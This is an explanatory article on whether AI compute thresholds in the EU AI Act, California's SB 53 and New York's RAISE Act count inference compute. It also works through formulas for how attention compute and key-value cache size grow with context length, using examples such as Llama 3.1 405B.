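# Measuring the scale of AI systems beyond training compute, including inference costs that grow with context length

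## Training compute, inference compute and context length

People who regulate or study artificial intelligence usually measure a system's scale by computation, most often by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to produce a model. Laws aimed at the most powerful models mostly rely on this figure. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ operations. A threshold on training compute does not count inference compute, the computation used to run the finished model. In many designs, inference compute grows faster than in proportion to the length of the text the model handles.

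Two invented systems show why that might matter. System A runs a model that took 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train. The model has 200 billion active parameters (the numbers it uses to process each piece of text), and it reads and writes about 1,000 tokens, or word pieces, in an ordinary task. System B's model took 8 × 10²⁴ operations to train and has 50 billion active parameters. But B runs many copies of its model in parallel for days on a single task, processing 100 million tokens before it delivers a result. By a common rule of thumb, a model uses roughly two operations per active parameter per token, so A uses 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per task and B uses 10¹⁹, which is 25,000 times as many. Only A's training compute exceeds the European threshold. Whether that is a mistake depends on which system is larger, which can't be determined from the training figures alone.

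Some systems already use as much inference compute on a task as B does. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for the company's most capable generally available model, describes engineering work that runs for days and involves hundreds of subagents, sometimes more than a thousand, each a separate model instance working on its own part of the job. Fable resembles B only in its heavy use of inference compute, since nothing suggests that it took little compute to train.

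### Operations, parameters and tokens

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one addition or multiplication of two numbers stored with a movable decimal point. Chip makers quote speeds in FLOP per second, which are easy to confuse with the total FLOP used in training compute thresholds. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) give the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion FLOP per second, or 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week. At that rate, a thousand A100s would need about a year to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, and longer in practice, since chips rarely sustain their rated speed.

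A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, arranged in layers. Text enters the model as tokens. Google's *Understand and count tokens* gives the length of a token as about four characters, so 100 tokens make 60 to 80 English words. To process one token, the computer does one multiplication and one addition for each parameter, which gives the rule of two FLOP per parameter.

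The rule counts active parameters because many models leave most of their parameters unused for any given token. In a mixture-of-experts model, a routing component sends each token through a few blocks of parameters and skips the rest. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* explains that this design separates a model's total capacity from the cost of serving a token. A model's total parameter count can therefore greatly overstate what it costs to run.

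Training sets the model's parameters. In the main stage, pre-training, the model predicts the next token across a very large body of text, and the computer adjusts the parameters after each batch to reduce the errors. Later stages refine the model, for instance by having it attempt tasks and reinforcing what worked. In the full sense, training compute covers all these stages. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, partly because fine-tuning, the usual later stage when they wrote, usually took about 1% as much compute. Inference is the use of the model after training, when its parameters no longer change. A developer pays for training once per model and for inference every time the model is used.

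### One request from input to answer

Suppose that someone asks a model with 100 billion active parameters, "What is the capital of Kenya?" Software cuts the question into perhaps seven tokens, six words and a question mark. (The cut varies between models, and providers usually put instructions of their own in front, which the example leaves out.)

In the first stage, prefill, the model processes all seven tokens in parallel. Each layer multiplies every token's numbers by the layer's parameters and performs attention, which passes information between tokens. For every token, the model calculates a key and a value. The key works like a label used to match the token with later ones, and the value is the information passed to them. The question mark means little by itself, but attention adds information from "capital" and "Kenya" earlier in the line. At the top layer, the model uses the combined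 information to calculate a probability for every possible next token, and software picks one, such as "The".

Decode produces the remaining tokens one at a time. "The" goes back into the model as input, and the model outputs "capital". This repeats until the model produces a marker that ends the answer. "The capital of Kenya is Nairobi." is eight tokens long, counting the full stop and the end marker. Prefill produces the first token, and seven decode steps produce the others.

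Every decode step uses the keys and values of all the tokens before it. The computer keeps these in memory, in the key-value cache, because recalculating them would mean processing the whole text again for every new token. The cache gains one entry per token, so the memory it takes grows in proportion to the context, meaning all the tokens the model is currently taking into account, including its own output.

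The model has now passed fourteen tokens through 100 billion parameters, which takes about 2.8 × 10¹² FLOP. An A100 running at its rated speed would do that much arithmetic in about a hundredth of a second, but a real answer takes longer. *Inference Economics of Language Models*, by the research group Epoch AI, divides the time into arithmetic, memory reads and writes, traffic between chips, and fixed delays. When a provider serves a model quickly, memory and delays limit the speed of decode, rather than arithmetic. A FLOP count is therefore a good measure of how much calculation took place but a rougher guide to how long it took or what it cost.

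Attention adds almost nothing to the compute for such a short request, but its share grows with length. In full attention, the model compares every token with itself and all earlier tokens, so the seven tokens of the question need 28 comparisons. A question a thousand times as long would need about 24.5 million, some 875,000 times as many, while the work done with the parameters would grow only a thousandfold. Attention is therefore the quadratic term in a request's compute, and the length at which it exceeds all the rest depends on the model's design.

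### How long contexts have become

Leading models now accept about a million tokens at a time. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists a context window, the maximum context length, of one million tokens for all four of the company's latest models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists 1,050,000, of which at most 128,000 can be output, and TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra*, an entry in a software directory, lists the same window for the model's November 2026 successor. Google's Gemini 4 Neon, also from November, takes a million tokens of input and output combined, according to NDTV Profit's *Google Rolls Out Gemini 4 Neon With One Million-Token Context Window*. Epoch AI estimates that a million tokens would hold ten copies of the first Harry Potter novel, but an agent that records its screen twice a second fills the same window in about half an hour.

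Rickard recounts in *The Context Length Observation* that the first model in OpenAI's GPT series accepted up to 512 tokens in 2018 and GPT-3 accepted up to 2,048 in 2020. GPT-4 began at 8,192 in 2023 and later reached 128,000. In data up to June 2025, Epoch AI found that the longest context windows on the market had grown about thirtyfold a year since mid-2023.

That rate, thirtyfold a year, is a poor guide to the present. Gemini 1.5 Pro had a window of two million tokens in May 2024, so the same growth would have led to 60 million by May 2025 and 1.8 billion by May 2026. Meta's Llama 4 Scout reached ten million in April 2025, but the leading models of late 2026 have windows of about one million, half of what Gemini offered in 2024. Cost is probably one reason. Epoch AI notes that Google DeepMind had a ten-million-token version of Gemini 1.5 Pro but did not release it because it was expensive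 to run.

The amount of context that models can use effectively has kept growing. Epoch AI also records the input length up to which a model keeps 80% accuracy on two long-context tests. That length was about 6,900 tokens for the September 2024 version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, a tiny part of its window, and fewer than 500 for Llama 4 Scout, which has a ten-million-token window. By June 2025 it had reached about 877,000 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 4 Neon now scores 95.2% on a different test, GraphWalks, with inputs of 256,000 to a million tokens. People will use longer inputs as models handle them better, so inference costs can rise even if the advertised maximum stays the same.

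Output limits have also risen. *From coding to cyber defence* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Google raised the maximum length of a single output from 64,000 tokens to a million with Gemini 4 Argon, and Google says the model can generate hundreds of thousands of tokens on a single task. A task can use more tokens than fit in any context window, so context length limits the compute for one request but not for a whole task. System B's 100 million tokens, for example, would fill a million-token window a hundred times, so B must spread them over many requests.

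### Why regulators count training first

Training compute is a good measure for regulators who want to identify powerful models, because it is available early and easy to obtain. A large training run can occupy tens of thousands of chips, so developers plan it in detail, and they can calculate the total compute beforehand from the model's design and the amount of data. A legal duty can therefore apply before release, or even during training, when the developer may need to guard the model against theft.

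Training compute also rises with capability. Experiments have established scaling laws, in which a model's prediction error falls as training compute increases, and lower error tends to bring better performance on practical tasks. Cost rises with training compute too. Assuming an Nvidia H100 chip rents for $1.80 an hour, Heim and Koessler estimate that computing costs about $7 million for a 10²⁵ run and about $70 million for a 10²⁶ run, excluding staff and everything before the final run. A threshold that high spares small firms and university groups. Heim and Koessler add that a developer cannot easily cut training compute without getting a worse model, and that a cloud company can check the figure without seeing the model's design or data.

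Training compute is not a good measure of danger because the links from compute to prediction error, from prediction error to capability, and from capability to risk are all loose. Heim and Koessler call it a very crude proxy for risk. They want compute thresholds to serve only as an initial filter for choosing which models to examine more closely, with capability tests to follow. They were responding to a 2024 paper by Sara Hooker, who doubted the proxy and warned that such thresholds may soon become obsolete.

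The most important weakness here is the link between training compute and capability, which holds for models that run in much the same way. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after pre-training can be worth as much as multiplying training compute by 5 to 20, and they expected the link to weaken gradually, if at all. If a system can also perform better by using more compute on each task, then two deployments of the same model, with identical training compute, can differ in capability by an amount that has to be measured.

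Inference compute has its own drawback as a first filter, because nobody knows before release how many people will use a system. Heim and Koessler rule out the number of users as an early test for this reason, and the objection applies equally to a system's total inference compute. It applies less to a cap on spending per task, which the provider sets and so knows in advance.

### Three meanings of scale

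Proposed measures of scale differ mainly in whether they track what a system can do on one task, how much people use it in total, or what it costs.

A threshold on training compute is meant to capture capability on a single task. That capability also depends on the inference budget, the limit on inference compute per task, and System B's is far larger. But higher spending doesn't guarantee better performance, especially when comparing models from different developers. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.5 percentage points higher than Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work, at about 5% of Fable's estimated cost per task.

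Counting total use can reverse the comparison between A and B. Suppose A handles 100 billion tasks a year and B handles 100,000. Over the year, A then uses 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP of inference compute, more than its training took, and forty times B's 10²⁴. Total use is the relevant measure for someone worried about reach, because a fault in a widely used system does damage even if no single answer is remarkable. Heim and Koessler suggest pairing training compute with the number of users to identify such models. European law already applies a user threshold to online platforms, which take on extra duties at 45 million monthly users in the Union.

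Cost is the hardest of the three to infer from a single number. At the list prices for Fable 5.2, 100 million tokens cost $4,000 if they are all output, $800 if they are all new input, and $20 if they are all input that the provider can reuse from its cache. Providers also differ in how they price long prompts. OpenAI charges double for input and one and a half times as much for output once a GPT-6 Astra prompt passes 272,000 tokens. Anthropic began charging one standard rate across the full million-token window for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 in March 2026, as the software developer Simon Willison noted. A provider that charges a flat rate may still pay more per token to process long prompts than short ones, and spread that cost across its customers.

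## Reading a legal threshold to see which compute it counts

A threshold for training compute can also count some inference, because developers run models while making them. A model runs when it learns by trial and error and when it writes text to train another model. It also runs after release, whenever someone uses it. The European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the largest models, treat these three kinds of inference as follows.

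| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ operations |
| Inference during training | Counts | Counts in reinforcement learning |
| Inference that generates training data | Counts, unless the data are public | Unclear |
| Inference after release | Does not count | Does not count |
| Who may change the number | European Commission | State legislature |

Few of these answers are in the sentence that contains the threshold. To find them for the AI Act, a reader needs one of its articles, an explanatory paragraph from the front of the Act, and guidelines published a year later.

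### The European threshold

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties for general-purpose models, those that can do many different tasks, on models with "systemic risk". Under Article 51, a model is in this group if it has "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model has them once the "cumulative amount of computation used for its training" exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP.

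The provider counts the compute. This is usually the company that developed the model and supplies it on the EU market, wherever it is based. A company that modifies someone else's model can also become a provider if the modification uses enough training compute. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) tell providers to estimate the total before the main training run starts, since they have to reserve the chips by then anyway. A provider that expects to cross the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks. If its estimate is below the threshold, it must still track the total throughout the model's life, including any further training after release.

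A company that keeps a model for its own use may never have to report it. Ord (2025) points out in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that models above the threshold face oversight only if they reach the EU market, so a developer could make its internal models much more capable without outsiders knowing.

A provider whose model crosses the threshold must test it, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The provider can argue that its model is an exception, but it must prove this, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. Safeguards don't support this argument, because the Commission considers that a model with good safeguards still poses systemic risk. The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), it can evaluate models,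 restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

The Commission can also change the threshold without reopening the Act by adopting a delegated act, under powers that the legislators gave it. Under Article 51, the Commission "shall" adopt such acts when they are needed to keep the threshold in line with the state of the art. The Commission has explained that it could adjust the figure, add other thresholds, or both.

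The figure has not changed so far. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, mainly delayed and simplified other parts of it. The European Commission's *Article 51*, an official online text that incorporates the amendment and marks changed passages, still gives 10²⁵ and shows no change there. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* reports that the amendment did not suspend or defer the duties on general-purpose models.

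Most of the pressure has been to raise the threshold. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher one to spare local firms. Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, recommended 10²⁶ because they thought the present figure would catch too many older models. By April 2026 the Commission had still not committed itself, although tens of models were likely to pass 10²⁵ within months, according to Bertuzzi (2026) in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*. Moving to 10²⁶ would shorten the regulator's list but would not address inference. It would remove System A, whose model took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and would not change System B's status.

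### Inference during training

The main example is reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own scored attempts at tasks. Generating an attempt is ordinary inference and takes about two FLOP per active parameter per token. Training on it takes about six, because the computer runs the text through the model and then works backwards through the layers to find how each parameter should change. Generation accounts for a quarter of the compute if a developer generates ten attempts and trains on all ten, but more than three-quarters if it trains only on the best one.

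The share can be far higher. AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind system from 2017, learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Erben and colleagues estimate that the search for each move took about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP and training on that move took about 10¹¹ FLOP. Counting only the training step would miss more than 99% of the total.

Language models haven't reached that ratio, as far as anyone outside the companies can tell, but developers now devote a substantial share of training compute to the later stages. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 20% of the compute for its R1 model on post-training. For Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, Ord gives a figure of about 10²⁶ FLOP for post-training, which is ten times the European threshold even without counting pre-training.

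This inference counts under European law, though that isn't obvious from Article 51 alone. Recital 111, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's articles, extends the count to activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment". The European Commission's guidelines state a more general rule that providers should include all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission will base its enforcement on them, so a provider that counts differently risks enforcement action.

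Erben and colleagues reach the same result with a narrower test. They would count a computation if it directly updates the final model's parameters or creates inputs that depend on the model's current state. AlphaGo Zero's games qualify because they reflected what the system could do at the time and would have been much less useful for training a different one.

The Commission also lists compute that a provider may leave out:

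- tests that only diagnose the model, such as safety evaluations;
- research that improved the model only through what people learned from it;
- training of auxiliary models, such as a reward model that scores attempts;
- training of a parent model whose outputs the new model learns to imitate, a method known as distillation.

The last two exemptions cover only *training* the helper models. Running a reward model to score millions of attempts uses a lot of inference compute, which seems to count under the general rule because the list doesn't exempt it. This is an interpretation of the wording, so a provider that uses a lot of compute for scoring would be wise to check.

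The same guidelines set a second, lower threshold, for which providers count only compute that contributes directly to parameter updates. The Commission takes more than 10²³ FLOP of this compute, together with the ability to generate language, images or video, as a sign that a model is general-purpose. (The consultation draft had proposed 10²², according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two versions.) One model can therefore have two correct figures for its training compute, and the larger one determines whether the 10²⁵ presumption applies.

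Context length appears in a footnote to the guidelines, where the Commission seems to have made a mistake. For large models of a common design, the Commission lets providers estimate training compute by multiplying six by the number of parameters and the number of training tokens. This estimate ignores the part of attention's compute that grows with context length. According to the footnote, this is safe if the number of parameters is much larger than one-twelfth of the number of tokens in the context. The 2020 paper on scaling laws that the Commission cites, by Jared Kaplan and colleagues, instead compares one-twelfth of the context length with the model's width, the number of values it holds for each token in a layer.

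One-twelfth of a million tokens is about 83,000. A model with a billion parameters passes the Commission's test because its parameter count is 12,000 times that figure, but its width would be perhaps 2,000, which is far too small. The error probably matters little for a model that did most of its training on short texts, but it could matter a good deal for reinforcement learning on very long tasks. Providers can't rely on the shortcut alone in that case, because the Commission also expects their estimate to be accurate within 30%, in their own best judgement.

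### Inference that generates training data

Developers increasingly train models on synthetic data, which is text generated by a model, often a different one. Generating this text is inference, and it often happens months before the new model's training begins. Recital 111 lists "synthetic data generation" among the activities that count toward the threshold. The European Commission asks providers to include this compute if the data are not publicly accessible, even for samples they rejected. If a model wrote 100 samples and the developer kept the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts.

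Erben and colleagues would leave out the compute used to generate synthetic data, though they admit that recital 111 suggests including it. They argue that synthetic data are reusable. A developer can store a dataset, train several models on it or sell it, so making it resembles collecting human text more than it resembles training. They also argue that it is hard to tell which parts of a dataset a model wrote, or which model wrote them. UltraFeedback, a collection of scored answers for teaching models human preferences, drew on 17 models, many of them from companies that don't disclose their compute. The compute used for each useful sample also depends on how many samples the developer threw away.

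The last of these objections is the weakest, since the Commission's rule about rejected samples answers it. Data can be hard to trace, especially data from the open web, which the Commission exempts for that reason. A developer that produced private data with its own models knows roughly how many tokens those models generated, but one that bought the data from another company may have to guess.

The study's better argument is that datasets can be reused, but this doesn't fully support its conclusion. Suppose three models learn from one private dataset. If the aim were to total the compute used in Europe, adding all the compute used to produce the dataset to each model would be wrong, because it would count the same compute three times. But the threshold is meant to give a rough estimate of each model's capability, and all three models benefited from the data. The same reasoning raises an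 awkward question about human-written text, which can improve a model just as much but adds only training compute to the count.

In a hypothetical case, a developer trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, which takes 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Two trillion of those tokens are synthetic. They are the best tenth of 20 trillion tokens that a second model, with 100 billion active parameters, generated using 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Under Erben and colleagues' method, the model stays below the European threshold. The Commission's method gives a total of 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the developer has to notify the Commission.

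Because public data is exempt, the developer could apparently publish the dataset, drop the 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP from its count, and fall back under the threshold with exactly the same model. The guidelines don't specify whether it could publish the dataset after the fact, or whether it would have to publish the rejected samples as well. Rejected samples also differ little from failed experiments in generating data, yet only the rejected samples count. A developer that discards nine-tenths of a batch counts all of it, but would count none of it if it abandoned the whole batch.

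Despite the dispute, private synthetic data clearly count for a provider deciding what to report today, because both the recital and the Commission include them. The Joint Research Centre's study is outside advice and does not represent the Commission's position.

### Inference after release

Article 51 refers to computation used for training, and recital 111 refers to activities before deployment, so the inference that serves users doesn't count toward the total. System B's figure will stay at 8 × 10²⁴ however many tasks it performs.

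Erben and colleagues defend this by arguing that companies building on a finished model would be the ones to add inference, and that a threshold aimed at developers should not cover them. That is true of some of the market, but developers also sell heavy inference themselves, as Anthropic does with Fable's subagents.

It is unclear whether the compute used to generate a model's answers to customers counts toward the threshold if the provider later trains the model on those answers. Running the model to serve customers looks like deployment, but the answers are also private synthetic data that contributed to the model's capabilities. System A uses 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP a year on its users' tasks, so if its provider trained on a quarter of a year's answers, the disputed compute alone would equal the European threshold.

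The Commission can also reach a model like B's through Article 51, which lets it designate a model whose capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts, and it must consider the criteria in an annex to the Act. Prighter's *Annex XIII* lists the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, training compute, and the kinds of input and output. The European Commission also mentions capability evaluations, the number of users, scalability and access to tools.

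Inference compute affects the evidence for designation, though it is not itself a criterion. B's model would look fairly ordinary in an evaluation that allows one short answer per question, but might look like one of the most capable systems available if many copies could work for days. So the power to designate can deal with heavy inference if evaluators test a model with the inference budget that people will actually give it. Ord similarly suggests that regulators rely more on capability tests that assume significant inference budgets.

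This process can miss a model. Even if B's model matched the most advanced models, and so belonged in the systemic-risk group by definition, its provider would have no duty to notify. The European Commission says that only training compute can trigger that duty until it adopts a delegated act. Someone at the Commission or on the panel therefore has to notice the model first, and the provider's duties begin only when it learns of the designation. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months. In an internal note from early 2026, the Commission made a review of the compute threshold a priority for the year but moved systemic-risk criteria down the list, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026).

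Context length has a small role in the process. When a provider above the threshold argues that its model is an exception, the Commission strongly advises it to describe anything relevant to the model's capabilities, including expected tool use and context length. Officials thus already treat context length as evidence of what a model can do, but they ask about it only after the model's training compute has crossed the threshold.

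### What the Code of Practice adds

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, contains more detailed measures for meeting the Act's duties. Ord notes that the Code requires developers of the most advanced models to account for inference compute.

The word "requires" needs some qualification. Uuk (2026) explains in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* that the Code is voluntary and that providers can use it to demonstrate compliance with the Act. The duty to evaluate a systemic-risk model is binding, and following the Code is one accepted way to fulfil it.

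The Code also doesn't help with classification, because it covers how a provider should assess a model that is already in the systemic-risk group. Providers in that group have to consider inference after release, but B's provider doesn't, because B is under the threshold and has not been designated.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. The total includes compute for the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. The compute a model uses to generate attempts during reinforcement learning should therefore count. It is less clear whether compute used to generate synthetic data counts, because the definition doesn't mention such data and has no equivalent of recital 111. A developer could reasonably argue that generating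 a dataset happens before the training run and so isn't part of it.

Developers that cross the threshold mainly take on transparency duties, including publishing a report when they release a model and reporting critical safety incidents to the state. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. High revenue doesn't bring a model below 10²⁶ operations under these rules, even if the revenue comes from running that model.

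California also lacks the European power to designate. Ord observes that the AI Act would allow regulators to move towards thresholds based on capability, but SB 53 would not. State officials can recommend a new definition, but the legislature would have to pass it. Until then, a model like B's would stay outside the law, even if everyone agreed that it was among the most capable in the world.

New York's RAISE Act also starts from 10²⁶ operations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it to follow California's law more closely, so the amended text is the one to use. The bill as first passed had a different definition, which included a test of training cost. California and New York both took the 10²⁶ figure from federal policy. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 required companies to report models above that threshold until President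 Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

### Whether the law is silent on inference

In *Beyond Training*, a survey of ways to govern AI systems while they run, Ansari (2026) concludes that every existing compute threshold is "silent on inference" and attaches no obligation to it. The evidence is a table covering the AI Act, Executive Order 14110 and a British code of practice. Only the AI Act's threshold is binding, because the order is no longer in force and the British code is not law. The table omits SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

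The claim is too broad for the AI Act. Recital 111 has named synthetic data generation since 2024. By the time Ansari's paper appeared, the Commission's guidelines had for more than a year counted the inference used to produce private training data. The Code of Practice attaches an obligation to inference after release for those who follow it.

Ansari's paper is about developers who keep training compute low and make up the difference with inference once the model is in use. Its argument needs only the narrower claim that such a developer would not cross any threshold in the AI Act or SB 53 by running a model more, and that claim is correct.

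## Calculating how the cost of a request grows with context length

Anyone who wants a rule to count inference after release must first be able to calculate the compute for a single request. For a model with full attention, processing n tokens takes about

2Nn + 2Ldn² FLOP,

where N is the number of active parameters, L is the number of layers and d is the attention width, a measure of how many numbers a layer uses to compare two tokens. The first term is the familiar rule of two FLOP per active parameter per token. The second is the quadratic term, which quadruples when the text doubles in length. Input and output tokens both count towards n, because the model passes every token through the same parameters and compares it with everything before it.

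### Where the quadratic term comes from

A layer divides attention among several heads, which run in parallel and compare tokens in different ways. For every token, each head calculates a query, a key and a value. The query is a short list of numbers that the head matches against the keys of earlier tokens. Llama 3.1 405B, an openly released model from Meta with 405 billion parameters, has 128 heads per layer. Each head works with lists of 128 numbers, according to *Parallelization Strategies for Dense LLM Deployment* (2026). Multiplying the number of heads by the length of each list gives an attention width of 16,384.

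To compare two tokens, the layer multiplies the later token's query by the earlier token's key, number by number, and adds the products to get a score. Over all the heads, this takes about d multiplications and d additions, or 2d FLOP. The layer then multiplies the earlier token's value by a weight based on the score and adds the result to a running total, which takes another 2d FLOP. Turning scores into weights takes a few more operations, a negligible number next to the 512 FLOP that each of Llama's heads uses on a pair of tokens. One pair therefore takes 4d FLOP in each layer and 4Ld in the whole model. *Sim-FA* (2026), a paper on simulating how chips calculate attention, derives the same factor of four from two matrix multiplications.

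The remaining factor is the number of pairs. The model compares each token only with itself and earlier ones, so the first token forms one pair, the second forms two, and n tokens form n(n+1)/2. The seven tokens of the question about Kenya therefore need 28 comparisons. For a long text, the number of pairs is very close to n²/2, and multiplying this by 4Ld per pair gives a total of about 2Ldn².

The division by two reflects how good software skips unneeded comparisons, although this saves slightly less than half the time. *FlashAttention-2* (2023), which presents a widely used program for calculating attention, reports that skipping them makes the program 1.7 to 1.8 times as fast. Its successor, *FlashAttention-3* (2024), counts FLOP the same way as the formula above, including the division by two. A provider that did not divide by two would report a quadratic term twice as large for the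 same request, so a rule that asks for this figure should specify whether to do so.

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020), which the European Commission cites, gives the compute per token as 2N + 2Ldn. This matches the average over a whole text. The first token takes barely more than 2N, while the last takes 2N + 4Ldn because the model compares it with all n tokens. The last-token formula applies to each step of decode, since each new token is the last one so far. *LIMINAL* (2025), a study of the limits on decode speed, likewise includes two attention steps in its formulas for a decode step, and each grows in proportion to the context.

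### The crossover length

The two terms are equal when n is N/(Ld), which is the model's crossover length. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives Llama 3.1 405B 126 layers and a width of 16,384. Dividing 405 billion by 126 × 16,384 gives a crossover of about 196,000 tokens. (The 405 billion includes some two billion parameters that the computer only looks up, without multiplying by them, but this changes the result by just half a percent.)

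The quadratic term makes up n/(n + c) of the total compute for a text of length n, where c is the crossover length. This share determines the growth exponent, which measures how steeply compute rises at a given length. With an exponent of 1.4, a text that is 1% longer takes 1.4% more compute. Lengthening a text by 1% adds 1% to the linear term and about 2% to the quadratic term, so the exponent is 1 plus the quadratic term's share. The exponent is near 1 for short texts, reaches 1.5 at the crossover and approaches 2 beyond it.

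For Llama 3.1 405B, the formula gives these figures:

| Tokens | First term (FLOP) | Quadratic term (FLOP) | Quadratic share | Growth exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 6.5 × 10¹⁵ | 2.6 × 10¹⁴ | 4% | 1.04 |
| 131,072 | 1.1 × 10¹⁷ | 7.1 × 10¹⁶ | 40% | 1.40 |
| 196,000 | 1.6 × 10¹⁷ | 1.6 × 10¹⁷ | 50% | 1.50 |
| 1,000,000 | 8.1 × 10¹⁷ | 4.1 × 10¹⁸ | 84% | 1.84 |

The last two rows are hypothetical because the model accepts at most 131,072 tokens, which is below its crossover. They show how much compute the same design would need with the context windows that leading models now have. Going from 8,000 tokens to a million would multiply the length by 125 and the compute by about 730.

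Smaller models of the same family have earlier crossovers, at about 61,000 tokens for the version with 8 billion parameters and 107,000 for the one with 70 billion. This is because a layer's parameters grow roughly with the square of its width, while its attention compute grows only in proportion to its width. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) shows that if models keep the same proportions as they grow, the crossover rises with the cube root of the number of parameters, so a model a thousand times as large would have a crossover at ten times the context length.

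For the standard design that Kaplan and colleagues describe, N is 12Ld², so the crossover is 12 times the width. The one-twelfth in the Commission's footnote comes from this relationship. The shortcut is almost exact for Llama 3.1 405B, where 12 times 16,384 is 196,608, but it gives a figure about 20% too low for the smallest Llama.

It can fail badly for a mixture-of-experts model. The largest version of Qwen3.5, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 397 billion parameters but uses only 17 billion for each token. Its model card lists 60 layers and an attention width of 8,192 (32 heads of 256 numbers each). If all 60 layers used full attention, the crossover would be about 35,000 tokens, less than a fifth of Llama's. The mixture-of-experts design makes the first term much smaller but doesn't change the quadratic term, so the quadratic term starts to dominate at a shorter context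 length.

(Qwen's card also lists a "hidden dimension" of 4,096, which is the number of values the model holds for each token between layers. Llama's two widths are equal, but Qwen's are not, and using the wrong one here would double the calculated crossover.)

### How much attention adds to a training estimate

A developer can also use the crossover, c, to judge when it can leave attention out of its training compute figure. Training multiplies both terms by about three, so if the training texts are n tokens long, the true total exceeds the usual estimate of six FLOP per parameter per token by a fraction n/c.

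Erben and colleagues tested the shortcut on Llama 3.1 405B in their study for the Joint Research Centre. Leaving attention out gave 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 6% less than the 4.06 × 10²⁵ from a more detailed calculation. Meta trained the model mostly on texts of about 8,000 tokens, but used texts of 131,000 tokens for about 5% of the training. With those lengths, the formula above gives 4.08 × 10²⁵, close to the detailed figure. Nearly half of the compute that attention adds comes from the 5% of training on long texts.

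The study recommends the shortcut for most cases but warns in a footnote that developers who train mainly on sequences above 100,000 tokens need finer formulas. If Meta had trained Llama entirely on texts of 131,072 tokens, attention would have added 67%, for a total of 6.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. With texts of a million tokens, the same number of parameters and training tokens would have required 2.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is over California's threshold.

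The figure of 100,000 is about right for a model like Llama but too high for many others. The shortcut's error exceeds the Commission's 30% margin when a text is longer than about 0.43 times the crossover. That limit is 84,000 tokens for Llama 3.1 405B and 15,000 for a Qwen3.5 with full attention in every layer. A provider can quickly calculate the limit for its own model from N, L and d.

Developers often pack several documents into one training sequence. Meta prevented attention between documents in the same sequence. If the software skips the comparisons between documents, the compute used for attention depends on the length of each document, so a calculation based on the full sequence length gives an upper limit.

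### Why FLOP understate the cost of decode

The formula gives the same total whether a request is mostly input or mostly output, but an output token generally costs a provider more than an input token because the hardware spends much of decode waiting for data from memory.

To produce one token, the chips must read the model's parameters and the request's key-value cache from memory. The model of inference costs that Epoch AI developed takes the time for reading or the time for arithmetic, whichever is longer, since the two can overlap. A provider can spread the cost of reading the parameters by serving many requests together, because each parameter needs reading only once for all of them. But every request has its own cache, which the chips must read in full for each new token. (When requests begin with the same text, software can share that part.)

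According to the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka, the size of the key-value cache for a single request, in bytes, is 2 × layers × tokens × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number, where the 2 accounts for storing both keys and values. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers and eight key-value heads with 128 numbers each. At two bytes per number, the cache takes about half a megabyte per token, so a full context of 131,072 tokens takes 68 gigabytes. For comparison, the H100 chips that Meta used for training have 80 gigabytes of memory each.

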